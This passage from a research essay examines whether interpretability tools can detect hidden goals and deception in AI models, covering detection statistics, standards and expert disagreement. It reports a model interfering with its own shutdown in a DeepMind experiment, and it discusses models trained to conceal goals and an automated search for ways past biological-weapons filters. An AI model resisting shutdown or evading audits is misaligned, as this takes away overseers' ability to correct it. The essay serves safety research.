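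Reference models are probably the most important item, because the error rates come from them, and there have to be a lot of them. If a method finds 7 of 10 planted goals, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If the chance of a hidden goal was 10% before the test and the false alarm rate is 5%, a clean result would lower that chance to between 0.8% and 7%. If the method finds 70 of 100, the range for the detection rate narrows to about 60% to 79%, and the chance of a hidden goal after a clean result narrows to between 2.4% and 4.5%.

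These ranges account only for chance variation in which planted goals were in the trial. Adding more planted models can't remove the difference between planted and natural goals, so a standard should also require testers to plant each goal in several ways and report the worst result as well as the average.

Ideally, the evaluator would build the reference models from the model under test, because a detection rate measured on Llama 3.3 70B may not hold for a frontier model with a different design. For a closed model, the developer would have to make dozens of misbehaving copies of its best product and let outsiders examine them. This would be expensive and require good security, but developers already make models like this for their own research.

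The UK's AI Security Institute found the threshold error in Apollo Research's deception probes when it rebuilt them, which it could do because Apollo had released its code. Outsiders could not have found a similar mistake in a probe that a developer runs on a closed model and describes in one paragraph of a system card.

A second team also needs to use independent tools. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic's assessment of that model because the AI evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. The paper argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. This concern applies equally to internal methods, where a language model often writes the labels for SAE features, sorts the flagged transcripts and reads the NLA descriptions. Using another company's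 model for the second run would be an easy improvement.

Public bodies have started work on parts of this. The UK institute has run auditing games for sandbagging, which come closest to the trials in the table. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, among other standards. ISO 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, so passing it wouldn't establish anything about a particular model's internals.

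InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI called for international technical standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and judging whether safeguards are adequate. The company wanted to develop them through the existing network of government AI institutes, which includes those of the UK, Japan, Canada and Kenya. Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law, and they would not be a licensing system or a compulsory check before release. There was still no agreement on basic standards for independent evaluation, let alone for internal methods.

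### Why internal tests resist standardisation

An output test is easy to move to a new model because the questions stay the same, but researchers have to rebuild most internal methods. They train a new SAE or NLA for each model, choose a layer again, find a new steering strength by trial and error, and set new thresholds. Two careful teams could follow the same written instructions and still make different choices at every step. Even with the same choices, retraining an SAE from a different random start can change many of its features.

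One response is to standardise the result instead of the procedure. The standard would require the whole procedure to find at least a certain share of the hidden goals in reference models built from the model under test, and to raise no more than a certain share of false alarms. It wouldn't specify details such as which layer to read, so teams could tune their tools as they liked, provided they finished before they saw the final set of reference models. Better methods could also replace older ones without a new standard. The weakness is that the result depends on the reference models, so a team could pass by becoming very good at finding the kind of goal that researchers like to plant.

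Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want to standardise more of the procedure. Certification bodies would run the same interventions on each new version of a model and confirm that its safety-critical circuits still behave the same way. This could work well for small updates. It is less promising for comparing very different models, because a new model may do the same task with different parts, so a change in the circuit wouldn't necessarily mean a change in safety.

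They also suggest designing models to be easier to inspect, with more separate parts, fewer concepts per neuron, and built-in logs for auditors. That would remove some of the retuning. They accept that such constraints reduce a model's raw capacity, which competing developers may not want to give up.

Many of the obstacles are human. Sengupta and colleagues list confirmation bias, the cost of expert labour, and "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny. Certification could make explanation theater worse. If a company needs an explanation of its model's internals to get a certificate or cheaper insurance, it has a reason to buy a convincing one, and an auditor with limited time may accept it. Requiring a testable prediction, such as how the model will behave on new cases, protects against this better than requiring a more detailed explanation.

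Automation could reduce the dependence on individual experts. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) argues that interpretability methods rarely connect understanding to action. It proposes a research agenda for a system that would turn an expert's question about a model into a testable hypothesis about its internals, look for the parts responsible, explain them, and predict the side effects of a correction before making it. The system is still a plan with proposed experiments, but if it worked, evaluators could score its predictions in the same way across many models.

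Secrecy and competition make all this harder, even for measurements much simpler than those in interpretability. On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported OpenAI's proposal that companies should have to prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability. The first test would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI wanted to define the levels partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

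Perplexity is a single number with an exact definition, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that its values are hard to compare between laboratories and that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values came from its internal code, and outsiders couldn't verify them. A rate of unstated evaluation awareness is much harder to compare because it also depends on the tool, the layer, the number of tokens sampled and which descriptions someone decides to count as mentioning a test, so two companies that both reported 6% could be measuring very different things.

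## Will reliable methods arrive? The experts' disagreement

Researchers who have read much of the same evidence disagree about whether internal methods will ever be reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take a reserved view in the *International AI Safety Report*, which they wrote with guidance from over 100 experts. They report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Internal methods ought to help with this problem, but Bengio and colleagues describe them as neither common nor known to be competitive with other evaluation techniques, and say that experts debate how promising they are. This could mean that the methods are worse, or that too few people have compared them fairly.

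### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI models that would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power and flaws that let users get around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix the problems they found, and scan it again to see how well the retraining had worked.

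Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own bet was that a reliable scan that worked even on very advanced AI would exist within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. If he was right about both predictions, the scan could arrive three years or more after the systems for which it is most needed.

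Amodei based his optimism on recent progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and had traced the steps by which models answer some simple questions. It had also run an auditing game in which several teams found a planted problem, some of them using interpretability tools. But Amodei also wrote that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most 3% of them. It's hard to see how a list with such large gaps could support a claim to detect most problems. He replies that partial success is still useful, because every advance makes it easier to diagnose a model. This is a good defence of the research, but it doesn't make the 2027 date more likely.

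In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei presented interpretability as one of four kinds of defence, alongside better training, monitoring models in use, and coordination through industry and law. He argued that developers should pursue safety in several independent ways because testing cannot cover every situation a powerful model will meet. Interpretability's distinctive value, in his view, is that it could in principle show what a model would do in a situation nobody can test.

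Anthropic's published safety plans contained a more modest goal than the one for 2027. By 1 October 2026, the company would use interpretability in its alignment assessments in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone" (*Previous goals*, 2026). Anthropic had high confidence in the parts of the goal that didn't involve interpretability, but only moderate confidence in those that did. It warned that internal work on a new frontier model might not be finished before release.

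On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) retired the wider goal that this was part of, in an update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It wrote that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards included interpretability evidence. The goal was for this evidence to add something to output testing, but Anthropic didn't report whether it had. It acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it had intended.

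The roadmap no longer includes any interpretability goals and doesn't mention the 2027 target. Dropping the goal doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic thinks the target is out of reach, because the retired goal covered several other things and Anthropic promised to publish more about its thinking. But nobody has measured how many naturally arising problems the current tools find, so Anthropic couldn't show that it had met the target even if it had.

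### Nanda's case for one layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded to Amodei in May 2025. He first presented his argument as a refutation of the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. On closer reading, he realised that Amodei hadn't explicitly claimed this, so he corrected the framing and apologised, adding that he had once believed it himself. He still disagreed with the weaker claim that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards.

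The usual argument for that claim is that a clever, deceptive model can write whatever people want to read but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. Nanda agrees that outputs can mislead, but thinks people who make this argument don't hold interpretability to the same standard. Concepts overlap in the activations, and the best tools for separating them make errors even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. He also thinks people can rarely be very confident about any complicated property of a complicated system in situations nobody can predict. He therefore doesn't expect research on its current course to make either interpretability or output testing highly reliable.

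Nanda still thinks interpretability is worth pursuing. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he said that finding deceptive AI even "mediumly reliably" would be incredibly helpful. According to Wiblin's summary, Nanda used to see a low chance that interpretability would be an enormously big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a medium-sized one. He would combine interpretability with other safeguards, since each might catch what the others miss.

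Some researchers think Nanda is too generous to output testing. Most experiments train a model to have a secret but do little to make it appear trustworthy in general. Commercial developers put far more work into how their models come across, so a real product's outputs may reveal less than a research model's, and its internals might be more informative by comparison. The concern is reasonable, but concealment can affect both kinds of evidence. When AuditBench trained its models harder not to confess, the internal tools also became less helpful.

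### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Neel Nanda has been more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability since mid-2024 and more optimistic about practical uses, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme. In his December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described his team's corresponding move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards work that researchers can test on current models.

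*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers choose an important safety problem and then a proxy task, which is a measurable task on current models that stands in for the problem. It advises them to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and to design new ones only if these fail. It says they can still explore out of curiosity, but should set a time limit and check their findings against a proxy task.

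In one of the team's investigations, simple methods were enough. A model had ten maths problems to solve, and its instructions said that it would be shut down and should allow this. It sometimes interfered with the shutdown, which could have been an early sign of self-preservation. A researcher read its written reasoning and found that the model was mostly trying to finish the problems, or suspected that getting round the shutdown was the real task. When the team told it that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, it stopped resisting entirely. Nanda told Wiblin that the team ended the project there, without using any interpretability tools.

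In his talk, Nanda also cited Anthropic's experiments with Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. DeepMind had similarly found earlier that its own SAEs did worse than simple probes.

The programme makes failure visible. If a method can't do its proxy task better than a prompt, it isn't worth more time. But a method can do well on a proxy and still be useless for the real problem, which Barez and colleagues count among the field's open problems. For example, a probe that catches lies planted by researchers may not catch the lies a model tells on its own. Pragmatic methods may also stop working once developers act on their results, since every attempt to remove what a method detects puts some pressure on the model to avoid detection.

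### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), written in a personal capacity, that people are giving up too early on the original aim of understanding neural networks completely. He compares the alternative to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each printout reveals only a little, and together they can give a misleading picture. A debugger that lets the programmer inspect the whole program as it runs often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong.

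He expects this kind of understanding to be most useful when a model's behaviour fits two very different explanations, one of which might be that it is scheming against its developers. He also expects future AI to look very different from current models. Knowing why a safety method works makes it easier to predict when it will fail, and people who know only that it has worked so far may get no warning.

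Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards this goal. They can replace a model's real activations with ones simulated from the written explanations of its features, then check whether the model performs as well as before. They can also test a proposed circuit with causal scrubbing, a demanding procedure that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. Gao writes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of. He finds this encouraging in one respect, because the field won't run out of ways to measure improvement. A sceptic could equally take the zeros as a sign that the goal is hopeless.

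The best evidence for his view is that explanations have become much smaller. In 2022, researchers worked out how a small model completes sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that bring in information from other words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved over 1,500 channels, and it still left out the part of each layer that processes each word separately. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but in new models trained to be easier to understand, not in existing ones. Gao thinks the method could be extended to existing models, and sees a fully understood version of GPT-1, OpenAI's very small first language model, as a plausible next aim.

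One commenter replied that full understanding is probably impossible, because a model absorbs so much of the world's detail that nobody could hold it all in their head. A weaker goal is for a person to be able to answer any one question about the model, given enough time. But to be certain of an answer, they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes it. Even good but uncertain arguments are hard to make, because other parts of a model often compensate when researchers disable one, and some parts work against the rest. If ambitious researchers accept uncertain arguments, it is also unclear how their aim differs from the pragmatic one.

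Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that pragmatic methods can only achieve so much. A developer who understands why an alarm went off can correct the cause, which leaves fewer problems hidden in the model than training only until the alarm stops. The commenter also thinks we should judge existing projects by where they might lead after ten years of work with a lot of help from AI. That is a good argument for keeping some people on the ambitious programme, but it offers little to an evaluator who has to judge a model this month. Gao himself accepts that full understanding might not be possible.

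### Doubts about the whole enterprise

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that explaining models from their smallest parts up is probably the wrong approach. They see large networks as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour depends on too many interactions for a short description of the parts to capture. They pointed out that years of effort had produced few practical results, and mentioned DeepMind's disappointment with SAEs. They would prefer researchers to work from the top down, starting with broad patterns in a model's activations that accompany a particular behaviour.

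This objection applies much more to circuits than to probes and steering, because an evaluator can use probes and steering without knowing how the model computes anything. Nanda answers part of the remaining objection by comparing interpretability to biology. Evolution didn't design organisms to be understandable either, yet biologists have learned an enormous amount that is useful without a complete explanation. But such partial understanding may not be enough for someone who has to rule out a rare and dangerous behaviour.

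Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had made a broader attack in 2023, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He disputed nearly every item on Nanda's list of ways interpretability might make AI safer, including the hope of auditing models for deception. He deliberately overstated his claims so that readers would argue with him about particular points, so the essay is more useful as a list of objections to answer than as a guide to what he thought most likely.

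Sceptics also often claim that interpretability has contributed nothing important to AI. Christopher Potts, in Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, considers this unfair. He recalls that in 2013 two researchers used a method for visualising what a network had learned to find an image classifier that outperformed all earlier ones. More recently, the discovery of the components that let models continue a repeated sequence led to better designs for another kind of language model. These examples show that looking inside networks can be useful. But in each case the researchers could check the benefit by measuring whether the new model performed better, and an evaluator searching for a hidden goal has no such check.

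Researchers inside the field are cautious as well. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the methods need conceptual and practical improvements before they can deliver many of the hoped-for benefits. Its contributors include people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities. Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They found it unclear whether current approaches are suitable and sufficient for the most serious failures, and they recommended treating interpretability as one methodology among many. They also warned that a partial or mistaken understanding can create false confidence. Between the two papers, developers started using several new tools, including NLAs, but the overall outlook hardly changed.

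### How reliable is reliable enough?

Some of this disagreement comes from different standards. Nanda doubts that methods will become highly reliable, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was to detect *most* problems. A method that found 70% of them would meet Anthropic's goal and also be consistent with Nanda's prediction.

Whether catching 70% of problems is useful depends on the other safeguards. If three safeguards each catch 70% of problems and their failures are independent, 2.7% of problems get past all three (0.3³). Six would let through only 0.07%, which is better than Nanda's standard. But if one problem in ten is invisible to every safeguard, at least 10% will get through however many safeguards there are. The case for adding interpretability therefore depends on whether it catches problems that the other safeguards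 miss. Some evidence suggests it can, such as the signs of unstated test awareness in Claude models, but nobody has measured how much it overlaps with the other safeguards on serious problems.

Since 2025, developers have mostly used internal methods in ways that require only moderate reliability. OpenAI uses its activation classifiers only to start investigations, and Anthropic's alignment assessments rely mainly on behaviour. In April 2025 Amodei himself thought it was too early to require model scans by law, because it wasn't clear what companies should have to do. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before a release.

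Experts also disagree about whether an interpretability finding would persuade people. Amodei hopes researchers will use interpretability to catch a model "red-handed" in the middle of a deceitful plan, which would help settle the argument about whether deception and power-seeking are real risks. One researcher who agrees with most of Nanda's argument is somewhat sceptical that evidence from a model's internals would convince other people if the model hadn't also behaved badly. Events so far support this doubt more than Amodei's hope, since no interpretability finding seems to have stopped a release by itself. But this is weak evidence, because no developer has reported a finding as clear as the one Amodei imagines.

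### Can anyone show that deception is absent?

The claim that a model is not deceptive is still the hardest to support. As Wiblin said to Nanda, someone who understood 90% of a model could still miss deception in the other 10%.

The problem remains even with a much better explanation. Suppose an explanation correctly accounts for a model's behaviour on 99.9% of prompts, and the model does something terrible on one prompt in a million. In a million prompts, the explanation fails on 1,000, and the terrible one could easily be among them. The evaluator therefore learns almost nothing from the 99.9% score about whether the model will do something terrible.

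One proposed way around this is to build a working copy of the model from only the parts researchers understand, and use it instead of the original. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could build such a copy, and it would leave out any deception in the remaining 0.1%. But researchers might think they understand a part when they don't. A feature's label describes roughly when the feature is active, but the copy would also reproduce the feature's exact strength, which could carry information the label doesn't mention. Also, no current explanation of a language model covers anywhere near 99.9% of it.

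Nanda told Wiblin about an older experiment that shows how researchers can mistake hidden information for missing information. A team edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the old fact. But when later researchers mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked in which city Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". Nanda thinks the edit may have added a new fact so strong that it overrode the old one, which was still there. He thinks the same often happens when developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Later experiments by Che and colleagues support this view, because brief fine-tuning restored much of the hazardous biology knowledge that had apparently been removed from their models.

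The evidence since 2025 has mostly favoured Nanda's view on this question. Cooney and colleagues judged current lie detectors too unreliable to rule out even one particular hidden belief. Searches have found planted behaviours, but many of these leave clear traces, so the successes are weaker evidence that searches would find natural ones. A search that finds nothing can still make a hidden goal less likely, as in the earlier calculation, without ruling it out.

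### Do models have a structure that people can understand?

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that they do, at least in any detail, and Gao is betting that they do. Results since 2025 are mixed. Heap and colleagues found seemingly interpretable features in random networks, and Méloux and colleagues found thousands of perfect explanations for one tiny network. Both results favour the doubters. Work by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Makou and colleagues is more encouraging for Gao, because it suggests that features or circuits that look different can still reflect the same underlying structure.

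The most persuasive evidence that models have some usable structure comes from explanations that led to a discovery. For example, an explanation of why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian led Anthropic to faulty training examples. But one successful explanation doesn't show that most of a model's behaviour has an explanation of this kind.

A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay raised a possibility that neither side discusses much. Researchers might be able to explain a model separately for each kind of input, such as medical questions or Python code, even if no single explanation covers them all. Evaluators could then check each area in which they expected people to use the model, but the explanations would not help them predict what it would do with an unfamiliar kind of input, which is where they most need predictions.

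The answer may also depend on how developers build models. Gao's team got far simpler circuits by training for simplicity, and Kumar and colleagues' two networks drew the same skull even though one was much more orderly inside than the other. So developers may be able to get models with clearer internal structure if they pay for it. Whether they will depends on economics as much as science, because models that are easier to understand may be less capable for the same cost.

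### Will AI researchers speed up the work?

Nanda's pessimistic forecast covers only what human researchers will achieve. He says he can't reason well about what would happen if enormous numbers of very capable AI systems worked on interpretability. They might make unexpected breakthroughs, or do things that are impractical for people, such as inspecting every feature in an SAE in detail. He would still prioritize having those systems monitor other AI directly.

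There is some evidence that AI can do parts of safety research very well. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and improved on their results. Anthropic also built an automated system that looks for ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It tested the system on eight questions with each of three generations of filters, and compared the results with the best attempts from people competing for rewards. The system won in 23 of the 24 cases and tied in the other. It took one or two days, compared with weeks or months for the competitions.

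But interpretability may be harder to automate. In both of these projects, a computer could tell whether an attempt had succeeded. An AI system's explanations of features can also be scored, but Heap and colleagues' results on random networks show that a good score doesn't mean the explanation has captured something the model learned. AI systems doing this research could optimise for such scores and produce millions of convincing but unfounded explanations. Stricter tests, of the kind Gao wants, would therefore become more valuable as more of the work is automated.

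The most direct evidence about automated interpretability is discouraging but limited. Zhong and colleagues' AI agent gained very little from its many attempts to make better use of internal tools. But it spent only about a day trying and used existing tools, so the result doesn't show what a large group of better systems could invent. Barez and colleagues also raise concerns about who would govern such automated work. If the AI systems doing the research might be deceptive, people would need a way to check the tools they produced.

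Faster research also doesn't guarantee that the methods arrive in time, because AI can speed up the development of more capable models too. Suppose that, at today's pace, reliable methods are six years away and dangerous models are three years away. If AI doubles the speed of both, the methods arrive after three years and the models after eighteen months, so the methods are still late, though by less. If AI doubles the speed of interpretability research but triples that of capabilities research, the methods arrive after three years and the models after one. In this example, the methods arrive first only if AI speeds up interpretability more than twice as much as it speeds up capabilities.

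### Are models changing faster than the methods?

Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. One practical reason is that researchers have to rebuild most of their tools for each new model, and Anthropic's last two releases before November were only three weeks apart.

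Almost all of the evidence on internal methods comes from transformers that also write out their reasoning, and Barez and colleagues list whether the methods transfer beyond transformers as an open problem. If the fears about looped designs like GPT-6 Astra's come true, evaluators will lose written reasoning, their easiest source of information, and will need internal methods more. Those methods might also be harder to use, since researchers have often relied on written reasoning to check what their tools found.

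There seems to be no survey that asks interpretability researchers when they expect reliable methods. The available forecasts come from individuals and companies, some of which have a commercial interest in the answer, and they concern different things:

| What might happen | Who expects it | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" | Amodei, April 2025 | As soon as 2026 or 2027 |
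| AI that automates or greatly speeds up the work of top research teams | Anthropic, 2026 | Plausibly as soon as early 2027 |
| Interpretability that reliably detects most problems | Anthropic's goal, April 2025 | By 2027 |
| A reliable scan for very advanced AI | Amodei, April 2025 | 2030 to 2035 |
| Highly reliable methods from human research alone | Nanda, May 2025 | Probably never |

Amodei's response to the gap has changed. In 2025 he mainly wanted to speed up interpretability with more researchers and money. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use for interpretability. By September 2026 he had concluded that this was not enough, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing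 the risks could keep up.

An Anthropic co-founder believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He named interpretability among the areas that would benefit. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

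Slowing down would help most if the methods mainly need more of the work researchers already do, such as building larger dictionaries and more reference models, and studying each new system for longer before its release. It would help much less if Nanda is right that the limits are fundamental, because a year or two of the same research would then improve the tools without making them highly reliable. Either way, evaluators could use the time to find out how often their existing tools fail.
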